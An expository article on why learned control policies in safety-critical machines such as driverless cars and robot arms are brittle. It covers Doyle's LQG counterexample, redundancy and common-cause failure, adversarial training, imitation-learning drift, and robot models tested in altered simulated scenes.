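# Brittle learned policies and robust design in machines that can kill: simplicity, redundancy and rare events

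## What brittle, robust and simple mean when lives depend on a machine

A safety-critical system is a machine or installation whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls or the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. For most of the twentieth century engineers specified the behaviour of such systems by hand. In 2012 neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, suddenly became much better at recognising images. Since then engineers have put learned software into safety-critical systems too, most visibly driverless cars. Learned software often outperforms anything written by hand, but it also fails in ways that nobody foresaw, and the usual remedies, such as extra sensors, backups and independent checks, make the machine more complicated. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical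 Applications* (2025), written by an expert committee, broadly surveys the problem as of the end of 2024.

### Terms

A policy is the rule that determines what a machine does in response to what it senses. A thermostat's policy can be very simple, such as switching the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A learned policy is one that a computer fits to examples or finds by trial and error. Some newer thermostats record their owners' adjustments for a few weeks and then set the temperature themselves.

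A policy is brittle if it performs well in expected conditions but fails sharply after a small or unforeseen change. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2021) gives the example of speech software that understands a caller from New York City but not the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. The National Academies committee describes a learned racing drone that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions beat it easily after a slight change to the track. Such failures do little harm on a telephone line or a racetrack, but in 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Its vision software had switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the car braked late.

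A robust policy keeps its performance acceptable across a stated range of disturbances, faults and unfamiliar conditions. A bridge that is robust for lorries of up to 40 tonnes, for example, may not be robust for lorries of 60. One way to get robustness is redundancy, which means having more than one means of doing the same job, as when a traveller with an early flight sets two alarm clocks. If both clocks run off the mains, a power cut stops them both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

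Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. Someone who learned to drive in Arizona meets it when they first drive in snow in Minnesota. Software trained on images from one MRI scanner loses accuracy on images from another. An edge case is a rare situation that the designers or the training data covered poorly or not at all. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. Participants in a European workshop observed that an edge case for one arrangement of sensors may not be one for another (Connected Automated Driving, 2021).

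The operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds or flight conditions in which a system is approved to work. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of automated driving, gives the example of a vehicle that may run only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A fallback is the safe action a machine takes when its main policy is no longer trustworthy. Many lifts, for example, go to a set floor and open their doors when the fire alarm sounds. A driverless car with a failing component might switch on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help.

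When a car leaves its operating domain, it can switch to a fallback only if something detects the departure. The detector may itself be a learned component that makes errors. If engineers set it to catch nearly every departure, it raises many false alarms, and making it less sensitive causes it to miss real departures.

### What two professions ask of a machine

Safety engineers list the harms a system could cause, estimate how often each could happen and how bad it would be, and combine the two into a risk. They then change the design until the risk falls below what society will tolerate. They also grade systems by how much depends on them. On the scale described by the National Academies committee, traffic lights might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. Systems at higher levels usually have more redundancy and undergo stricter tests.

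Machine-learning researchers begin with data. They traditionally train a network to make its average error over all the examples as small as possible, and the easiest way to do that is often to do worse on rare cases and better on common ones. A plain average also ignores severity, so mistaking a child for a shadow counts the same as mistaking a van for a lorry unless engineers give the first error more weight. A conventional component has a written specification that an inspector can check, whereas a learned component's specification is its training examples, and no set of examples covers every combination of inputs.

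In the National Academies committee's comparison, the best vision program correctly labelled 97.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion, or 99.9999999% correct. The comparison is rough because ImageNet consists of separate pictures, while a car's cameras photograph the same pedestrian many times, so one wrong label need not cause a crash. But errors also come in runs, as they did in Tempe, so a hundred frames of the same confusing scene do not give the system a hundred independent chances to label it correctly. The committee concludes that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone, and that engineers must build systems that meet the target from learned components that fall short of it.

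Many engineers would rather collect more data. Cummings doubts that this is enough, since every new sensor and every new set of conditions requires more examples. Learned vision has improved a great deal since 2021, but her doubt depends less on the state of the technology than on how many kinds of surprise the world contains. Philip Koopman (2018), a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, calculated the effect of that number in slides for a NASA workshop. In his example, a car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the testers see every kind about ten times and with luck can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the testers see about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million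 miles to only 1.01 million.

Both versions of the car meet about a thousand surprises during the test, and only repeated surprises distinguish the two. Koopman calculates as if each surprise were a separate fault needing its own repair, which is probably too pessimistic for a learned policy because training on one odd object can help with others like it. Engineers have to measure how much it helps.

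### Four things called simple

A simple design has few parts, but engineers who praise simplicity do not all count the same parts.

Some people judge how simple a machine is by counting its sensors. By that measure, a car that relies on cameras is simpler than one that also carries radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Others count modules, the pieces of software that each do one job. The typical driverless car in the National Academies survey has eight modules for vision alone, and more modules to combine their outputs, locate the car and plan its path.

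Simplicity can also mean short rules that a person can read, such as "Stay two seconds behind the car in front." Anyone can work out what a car following that rule will do in a given case. Some engineers also call a design simple when it has few hand-built parts and one large network does nearly everything, turning camera images into a path or steering commands. That network may hold billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read through them to find the gaps in what it has learned.

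A car can therefore be simple in one sense and complex in another. A car with only cameras and a single neural network has one type of sensor and one module, but no rule that anybody can read. Another might have three types of sensor and twenty modules, but control emergency braking with ten lines of code.

### The case for simplicity and the case for robustness

A part that is absent cannot fail, drift out of adjustment or conflict with another part, which is the point of Elon Musk's maxim that the best part is no part. If a machine needs all of its 100 parts, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, the machine works about 90% of the time. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten modules make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Testers cannot try every pair in every condition, so faults stay hidden, sometimes in a backup that has been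 idle for years. Engineers can also sometimes prove that a short rule is right for every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. The methods for proving this about neural networks do not yet scale to large ones.

Robustness matters because, in a machine that works nearly all the time, the deaths come from rare failures, and a design with no backups cannot compensate when one occurs. If the only sensor gives a wrong reading, every later stage relies on it. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and a radar does the same. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If one miss in ten has a cause that disables both, the pair fails about once in 10,000 encounters, which is a hundred times more often than if the misses were independent but still ten times less often than either sensor alone.

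Both arguments are sound, and they are about different kinds of failure. A machine with spares has more parts that can break, but it is less likely to fail at its job. An extra part is worth having if it prevents more deaths than it causes. To judge that, designers need to know how the part fails, and above all whether it fails at the same time as whatever it backs up.

### Two imaginary taxis

Two imaginary fleets of driverless taxis, one using design A and the other design B, each make 500,000 trips a week. Design A completes 99.9999% of its trips and kills someone on the remaining one in a million. Design B stops needlessly on 1% of its trips and kills someone on one in 100 million.

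| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed as planned | 99.9999% | about 99% |
| Needless stops per week | none | 5,000 |
| Average time between deaths | 2 weeks | nearly 4 years |
| Expected deaths in ten years | 260 | 2.6 |

A has a far better success rate than B, which spoils 10,000 times as many trips. A short trial would also favour A. Over 100,000 trips, A has about a 90% chance of killing nobody, while testers would see B stop needlessly about 1,000 times. Random tests can use almost their whole budget on trips where nothing goes wrong, which is the central problem in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the Norwegian certification company DNV. A's success rate of 99.9999% also falls short of the standard in aviation. Someone who took a Design A taxi every day would go about 2,700 years, on average, before a fatal trip. The National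 Academies committee gives a figure of about 25,000 years for someone who flew on a commercial jet every day, at the 2022 accident rate.

B's 260,000 stops a year also do harm. Passengers miss trains, the cars behind have to brake, and the queue may hold up an ambulance. Choosing B over A means accepting about 10,100 needless stops for each life saved. If each stop delays twenty people by five minutes, those stops use up a little under two years of human time, far less than most victims of a fatal crash lose. But B's advantage would disappear if the stops also led to about one death per 10,100 that B's record left out, through rear-end collisions or delayed ambulances. Stopping in a live freeway lane is much more dangerous than stopping at a kerb, so the right fallback depends on the operating domain. In SAE International's example of a freeway fallback, the car leaves the active lanes before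 it stops.

Designers can choose options that fall between A and B. A car whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and look again from closer, as the National Academies committee recommends, and many of B's stops would become brief delays. Better sensing can reduce both deaths and needless stops. If the sensing stays the same, a more cautious setting usually means fewer deaths but more stops.

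Expected deaths, the figure that favours B, is also an average, but unlike a success rate it weights failures by the harm they do. Koopman (2024) objects that it still leaves out who bears the risk. Of 74 robotaxi incidents involving the San Francisco Fire Department, 11 were in the Tenderloin, a poor district of the city. A citywide average could never reveal an unfair burden on the district, although establishing one from this count would require knowing the district's share of robotaxi traffic.

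Regulators now face the same choice of measure. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for driverless systems in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. One of the instruments, a draft regulation under a 1958 treaty, is still pending. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Because "unreasonable" and "competent" are not numerical limits, someone will have to decide how many needless stops are acceptable.

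### What the eight cases test

A 1978 theorem addresses whether a mathematically optimal controller has any margin for error. Robot arms and a Go program show how much of a learned skill remains outside training conditions, and simulated driving compares hand-written rules with learned planners. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the consequences of relying on a single sensor, and Ariane 5 shows whether a backup computer helps when it shares the main computer's fault. An AI-flown fighter jet tests whether a simple monitor can keep a complex policy safe. Tesla has removed some types of sensor from its cars and Waymo has kept several, so their records provide evidence about both choices on public roads.

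## An optimal controller with no margin for error

Many machines use feedback to correct themselves. They measure how far they are from a target, act to reduce the difference, and measure again. Feedback can also increase the error if the corrections are too strong. For example, someone who finds the shower too cold may turn the tap too far, get scalded, and turn it too far back, and these swings may grow. Engineers call a system stable if disturbances die out and unstable if they grow.

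Gain is the strength of a machine's response to a command, and the gain margin is how far the gain can change before the system becomes unstable. If an autopilot designed for a rudder of strength 1 can hold a ship's course with any rudder from half to three times that strength, its gain margin runs from 0.5 to 3. Engineers need some margin because real actuators (the motors, valves and rudders that carry out commands) never quite match the model. Motors weaken as batteries run down, and a rudder pushes harder at high speed.

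### The best controller on average

Few machines can measure everything their controllers need. A compass gives a ship's heading, for example, but not how fast the ship is turning. A state estimator estimates the missing quantities. It uses a model of the machine and the commands sent so far to predict the next sensor reading, and corrects its estimates in proportion to the prediction's error.

An LQG controller combines the most accurate estimator, the Kalman filter, with the best feedback rule. The letters stand for linear (doubling a command doubles its effect), quadratic (the penalty is a sum of squared deviations and squared commands) and Gaussian (the random noise follows a bell curve). If a system fits that description exactly, no other controller has a lower average penalty.

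A machine that measures every quantity exactly needs no estimator, and its optimal controller has a very wide margin. According to *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023), the system stays stable as long as the actuators have more than half their expected strength, with no upper limit. Engineers still rely on this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares two controllers for aircraft that roll from side to side without being commanded to. Both had equally large margins on the aircraft tested, but only the one based on the optimal regulator was guaranteed to have them at every flight condition.

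In the 1970s nobody knew whether any such guarantee still held when an estimator was added. John Doyle, working for Honeywell, answered the question in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978), whose entire abstract reads "There are none." The paper shows this with a counterexample.

### Doyle's example

Doyle's system has two states, x₁ and x₂, and one sensor, which measures only x₁:

- rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
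- rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + m·u + w
- sensor reading = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, w is a random disturbance of intensity s, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The number m is the actuator's true strength, which is set to 1 in the model. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The designer wants to minimize the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q gives deviations much more weight than effort.

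The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal estimator corrects both estimates by d times the error in the predicted reading, with d = 2 + √(4 + s). The whole system is stable only if both of these expressions are positive:

- 1 + (1 − m)df
- d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

With q = s = 60, f and d are both 10, so df is 100. The first expression falls to zero when m reaches 1.01, and the second when m drops to 0.92. An actuator just 1% too strong therefore makes the optimal controller fail, and so does one 8% too weak. (Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a full calculation puts the lower limit at about 7%.)

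| q and s | f and d | System unstable if the actuator is too strong by | or too weak by |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 4 | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% | 8% |
| 9,996 | 102 | 0.01% | 1% |

The trouble comes from the estimator, whose model assumes an actuator of strength 1. If the real actuator is stronger, each command moves the machine further than predicted, so the estimates go wrong and the feedback rule acts on them. In both expressions df multiplies the actuator's error, so the more forceful the corrections, the smaller the error the design can tolerate. Doyle remarked that engineers often raised q or s believing this would make a design less sensitive, but in this example it makes the design more sensitive.

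The failure can also be slow enough to be easy to miss in a short test on a workbench. If time is in seconds and the actuator is 2% too strong, a deviation doubles about every 16 seconds, compared with every 0.7 seconds without control.

One counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that every LQG controller is fragile. Doyle himself advised testing the margins of each design separately. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a way to calculate how much model error a particular design tolerates. The problem also occurs outside textbooks. For the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) found that pure LQG controllers had unacceptable margins, while the existing hand-tuned controller met the requirements.

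### Why learning does not remove the problem

Doyle's controller contains no neural network and has a perfect model of the nominal machine. It is brittle because it is optimal for that machine alone. A policy trained by trial and error in a simulator to minimize the same average penalty would at best arrive at the same controller. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) uses a version of the example in which the controller acts in discrete steps, as a computer does. That version becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.07% too strong.

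Runs of the real machine would reveal the actuator's true strength, but it may take a great many of them. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on any method that learns a linear controller from recorded runs. Once there are enough runs, the expected cost exceeds the optimum by at least H/(4IN) for the least favourable system close to the one under study. N is the number of runs, I is the information each run carries about the unknown quantity, and H measures how steeply the cost rises as the estimate of that quantity gets worse.

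In Lee and colleagues' variant of Doyle's example, the unknown quantity is the actuator's strength. As the penalty on control effort and the sensor noise shrink, H grows without limit while I levels off. Making both 100 times smaller multiplies the data needed for the same result by about 1,000. Lee and colleagues add that no controller can make some systems robust, so engineers may have to change the machine itself. In Doyle's example, adding an accurate sensor to measure x₂ would restore the wide margin. The machine would have more sensors, and in that sense be less simple, but it would no longer need an estimator.

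### Designing for a set of machines

In the years after Doyle's paper, engineers developed robust control, which means designing for a whole set of possible machines instead of a single nominal one. Suppose a drone hovers over a mark and a gust pushes it sideways once a second, with an average squared push of 1. The drone measures its offset exactly and tries to correct some fraction of it. If the motors match the model, it is best to correct the full offset, and the average squared offset is then 1. But if the motors are 1.9 times as strong as modeled, the same command overshoots the mark by 90% of the offset every second, and the average rises to 5.3.

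A designer who knows only that the strength lies between 0.5 and 1.9 can choose a fraction of five-sixths. The worst average anywhere in that range is then 1.5, and the average on the nominal drone is 1.03, or 3% worse than the optimum. The drone still becomes unstable if its motors are more than 2.4 times as strong as in the model.

For larger systems, a common method is to set an H-infinity bound, which limits how much the machine can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. Adding one to the LQG design improved the margins in the LIGO study. An older remedy, loop transfer recovery, follows a suggestion in Doyle's paper. The designer gives the estimator a false noise level, chosen so that it relies less on its model of the actuator. This makes the estimates less accurate on the nominal machine but can widen the margins a great deal. It doesn't work with every choice of noise, since raising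 s in Doyle's example only narrows the margins.

### "Robust yet fragile"

Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson later argued more generally, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, that systems tuned for high performance under expected disturbances become hypersensitive to design flaws and to disturbances nobody planned for. They illustrated this with a toy forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Sparks land in some places more often than in others, and a spark that hits a tree burns it and every tree connected to it. A program plants trees one at a time, each where it most increases the expected number left after a fire.

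In the finished forest, trees survive on more than 90% of the land on average. It has many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken blocks where they are rare. But one tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through. If sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, the largest blocks become the most likely to burn. A forest planted at random keeps far fewer trees, but small changes of this kind hardly affect it.

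In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) applied the thesis to complexity itself. In their view, a machine that works only under ideal conditions needs just a small fraction of the parts in a real one. Most of the other parts handle disturbances, but they also create new ways to fail, so designers add still more parts. Alderson and Doyle also expect anyone who claims a system is robust to specify which disturbances it can handle. Otherwise the thesis would be hard to refute, because its defenders could call any failure unexpected after it happened.

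The physicists Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer objected in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002) that much of the fragility comes from the choice of goal. Their forester still optimises, but gives extra weight to large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate caution and to 0.888 with more, but very large fires became much rarer and the loss of the whole forest became impossible. They expected the resulting smaller blocks of forest to also limit the damage from a faulty firebreak or a change in the sparks, but did not test this, and they warned that caution could lower the yield more in other models.

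Carlson and Doyle themselves noted that engineers can back off from the peak yield, so the two sides differ mainly over how much fragility must remain. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) calls a system's intricate structure and its "robust yet fragile" behaviour "inevitably intertwined". The forest example supports a weaker claim, that maximising an average creates hidden fragility and that giving up a little of that average can remove much of the fragility. Limiting the size of blocks also contains a fire whatever started it, so the forester need not foresee every cause.

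### Adversarial training in robots

Neural networks can also have very small margins. On one robot, changing each colour value in a camera image by at most 2 steps out of 255 turned a "stop" gesture into a "start" gesture, though no person could see the difference. Adversarial training is a remedy that, like robust control, prepares for the worst disturbance in a set the designer chooses. For each training example, a program searches for the small change that causes the largest error, and the network trains on the altered example.

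Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested that robot in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. It followed a person from about a metre away, using one network to recognise gestures and another to turn lidar readings into movements. With ordinary training, contrived lidar readings could make the second network drive the robot forward when a large object stood 10 centimetres ahead. The researchers retrained this network with a mathematical guarantee against this, at three levels of strictness, and tested every version in seven scenarios, such as a narrow hallway.

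| Guarantee | Accuracy on held-out lidar readings | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The gesture network made 2 errors with ordinary training, 2 after adversarial training against changes of one colour step, and 18 after training against changes of two. Seven scenarios are too few to separate level 1 from level 2, but performance clearly collapsed at the strictest settings. None of the scenarios included an attack, so the trials measured how much robustness training harmed normal performance but didn't test how well it protected against attacks. A short rule outside the network that blocks forward commands whenever an object is within 20 centimetres would give the same protection as the lidar guarantee without retraining.

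A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models and found that larger networks and newer training methods had reduced the tradeoff. The best ordinary gesture network was right on 94.1% of new images, but on only 0.8% of validation images under attack. The largest network, with the most advanced adversarial training, scored 88.9% and 89.7% respectively. The researchers still concluded that the lost accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness. For gestures, that depends on how likely an attack is, since the second network was about five points less accurate on new images but almost ninety points more accurate under attack.

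Their driving results support the conclusion better. The networks steered a simulated car in closed-loop tests, where a small steering error changes the next image and errors can build up. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions like those in their training data. None of the networks trained against the strongest attacks drove safely. Adversarial training made the networks resist tiny changes in pixels, but it also caused more crashes in autumn scenes, which were absent from the training data.

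Later work has found ways to gain robustness with less loss of ordinary performance, mostly by training on failures that a robot could plausibly meet. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023) studied simulated robots that help people with physical tasks. Two existing robust methods made the robots worse at helping people who moved normally. Further training on failures found by a search gave the most robustness, and the robots still performed well in ordinary conditions.

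Such training still covers only the failures the search finds. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a four-legged robot had trained mainly against pushes from the front and back. A program built to find weaknesses learned to topple it by pushing it to the left. Further training fixed that, but the robot still fell when pushed to the right until a second search found that weakness too.

Adversarial training may not have to be repeated in full for every task. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They took the changes that adversarial training had made to networks for some tasks and added them to networks for others, with no adversarial training on the new tasks. In physical trials with printed patches designed to confuse the robot, average success rose from 20.3%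 to 45.8%. The robot still failed more than half the time, and the defence worked better against some forms of attack than others.

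## Robot arms and a Go program tested outside their training conditions

Doyle's controller fails when the machine differs slightly from its model, but a policy trained by imitation learning can fail even on the machine it was trained on, because its own small mistakes lead it into situations missing from its training examples. In imitation learning, an expert drives a car or guides a robot arm while a computer records the sensor measurements and the expert's actions. A network then learns to predict the actions from the measurements. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses only these recordings.

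### How a copied skill drifts

Suppose a network has learned to steer from recordings of a careful driver who nearly always stayed in the middle of the lane. The recordings contain thousands of views from there and almost none from the edge. When the network drives, it steers slightly too far to the right. The next image shows the road from ten centimetres off centre, where the network had fewer examples, so it steers a little worse. The car moves further right, where the network had even fewer examples. A person would steer back towards the middle at this point, but the recordings contain no example of this because the driver never got this far over.

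The policy causes this distribution shift itself, and engineers call the result compounding error. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how costly the drift can be. Their result appears in a paper with a third researcher, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let ε be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a situation the expert would reach. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then:

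- cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The square arises because increasing T raises both the chance that the policy makes a first mistake and the number of later steps that mistake can spoil.

For example, suppose a policy errs once in 1,000 steps and the task has 100 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes per run. But suppose the policy errs at every step after its first mistake. About one run in ten then includes a mistake, and those runs have about 50 mistakes on average, so the policy makes about 5 mistakes per run overall. The bound is 10 mistakes per run. Doubling the task to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of mistakes, to about 19 per run.

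### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task, and the computer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert marks each of those situations with the action he or she would have taken there.
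4. The computer adds the new examples to all the old ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and goes back to step 2.

If the first policy drifts to the edge of the lane, the second has examples of how to steer back. After enough rounds, at least one policy has a cost no higher than the expert's plus uTε and a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert needs three steps to recover, u is about 3, and the policy in the example above would add about 0.3 to the cost, plus the constant, instead of as much as 10.

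The guarantee depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong action sends a car over a cliff, u is as large as the number of steps remaining, and the cost can again grow with the square of T.

Ross and colleagues tried the method on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A very small policy learned to steer from a person's driving, using images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. With behaviour cloning, recording more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were all alike and none included a recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well back. A policy cloned from it often got stuck pressed against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. DAgger found those positions in its early rounds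 and collected examples of getting out of them.

Step 2 lets a half-trained policy drive. This is harmless in a game, where a kart can fall off the track hundreds of times, but on a real road engineers need a simulator, or a safety driver who takes over before a mistake becomes a crash.

### When actions are continuous

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts a mistake whenever the policy's action differs from the expert's. This works for a game controller with four buttons, but a steering angle can take any value. If the expert chooses 3 degrees and the network outputs 3.01, that counts as a mistake. Even an excellent network therefore has a mistake rate ε close to 1, which makes the bound useless.

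In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured error as the distance between each action and the expert's. They proved that for some tasks, a learned policy's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. After 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130, and after 200 it is about 17,000.

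These tasks look easy. The machine moves smoothly and settles down after a disturbance, both by itself and under the expert's control, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. But the learner has only recordings, with no model of how the machine responds to commands and no way to try anything out. The learned policy must also be simple, which in this proof means that it is a smooth rule from the present state to an action and that any randomness in it is the same in every state. This definition doesn't involve the number of sensors or modules. Under these conditions, the choice of training method makes no difference.

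A simple example from the paper shows the cause. Suppose a machine multiplies its offset from a target by either 1.1 or −1.1 at each step, then adds a command. The learner isn't told which. An expert on the first machine cancels the offset with a command of −1.1 times the offset, and an expert on the second uses +1.1 times the offset. Both experts keep the offset at exactly zero, so their recordings contain no corrections and are identical. When the learner makes a small error, it must respond with a command of k times the offset. The offset is then multiplied at each step by 1.1 + k on one machine and by −1.1 + k on the other, and no value of k makes both multipliers smaller than 1.1 in size. At 1.1 per step, an error of one millimetre grows to 117 millimetres after 50 steps.

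This toy machine is unstable if left alone, unlike the machines in the main proof. A policy that did nothing would be safe for those machines, but it would not be copying the expert. Any smooth policy that copies the recorded movements well makes at least one of the possible machines unstable.

A policy with a memory could avoid the problem in the toy example by observing the offset for one step, inferring which machine it was controlling, and choosing the right correction. Roboticists already use several kinds of policy that don't meet the proof's conditions. In action chunking, the network outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before the network receives another observation, so errors have fewer chances to feed back. Diffusion policies generate each action from random noise, and the spread of their actions can vary with the situation.

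Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard tasks. As they trained a network by behaviour cloning, its error on held-out recordings fell while its error in use rose, so an engineer who looked only at the recordings would have thought it was improving. A diffusion policy did better, and with chunks of four or eight actions its error didn't grow exponentially. But sending the machine random commands worked better than any learned policy, because the machine settled down by itself.

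Action chunking adds risk when people are nearby. A robot that takes ten actions a second and plans eight at a time moves for 0.8 seconds without reacting to anything new, such as a hand in its path.

Another remedy is to record better demonstrations. If the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, and the expert's corrections stabilise the machine, the error grows only in proportion to H, even with plain behaviour cloning. One way to spread the demonstrations is to add small random disturbances while the expert is in control, so that the recordings include recoveries. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies further.

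The guarantee for widely spread demonstrations also covers machines that are unstable when left alone, like a pole balanced on a fingertip, but action chunking has no guarantee for them. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that without widely spread demonstrations, every method that learns only from recordings has an error that can double at each step on the worst of these machines, until it reaches the maximum.

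### Robot arms in altered scenes

Compounding error begins with the policy's own mistakes, but the surroundings can also change, for instance when somebody moves the camera. In 2025, two groups tested the effect of such changes on vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Both ran closed-loop tests on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

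Scores on LIBERO had become very high, but its test tasks are almost the same as its training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they differ only in the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to see.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one condition at a time. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They also started the arm in a different pose, moved the target or added other objects, reworded the instructions, changed the lighting and the textures of walls and tables, and blurred the images. The table gives the share of tasks completed, for the ten models on average and for two of them.

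| Change | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 28.5% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 30.5% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise and blur | 50.8% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 67.5% | 92.4% | 78.5% |

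Four of the ten models are versions of the same design, so the averages don't represent robot models in general. Even so, changes to the camera and the starting pose reduced performance by far the most. Both alter the geometry of the task. A movement that reaches the bowl on a white table also reaches it on a brown one, but misses it if the arm starts in a different pose.

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times on each pair of changes. It consistently performed worse than they would have expected if the two changes acted independently. A safety case based on separate tests of fog, glare and a bumped camera could therefore overstate how well a robot copes with two of them together.

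A second camera helped when the first was moved or blacked out. OpenVLA-OFT uses a fixed camera that views the whole scene and another on the arm's wrist. When the fixed camera was moved, the model completed 59.7% of tasks, but a version without the wrist camera completed only 16.8%. When the fixed camera's image was blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still completed 43% to 67% of tasks. The wrist camera provides redundancy in these cases because moving or blinding the fixed camera doesn't affect the wrist camera's view. It didn't help when the arm started in a different pose, which does change that view. In that test, the version without the wrist camera did slightly better, completing 43.7% of tasks against 37.2%.

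### Memorised motions

The models coped fairly well with reworded instructions, but OpenVLA-OFT did so because it mostly ignored them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions altogether, it did about as well as before on the group of LIBERO tasks that involve picking out objects. They then changed the target, asking for the tomato sauce, for example, in a scene where the model had learned to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still reached for the original object.

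The models also seem to have learned the positions of objects more than their appearance. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene hardly affected five of the models, but moving the target caused large drops in performance.

Zhou and colleagues found the same thing with OpenVLA, π0 and a newer model, π0.5. In one task the arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. The arm still picked up the salad dressing when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". Models that scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to 0% on some of the altered ones. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the researchers moved the object more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 once they moved it about 0.4.

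Memorised motions are a natural result of the training. If each scene in the training data goes with the same task, a network can get a low error without using the instruction, and if the bottle is always in the same place, the network doesn't need to locate it either. A policy that locates the bottle and one that moves to its usual position can both score highly on LIBERO, but in a factory the second would close its gripper on whatever was there, including a hand.

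The results come from simulations, and from models that were available in 2025. Newer ones have improved a good deal.

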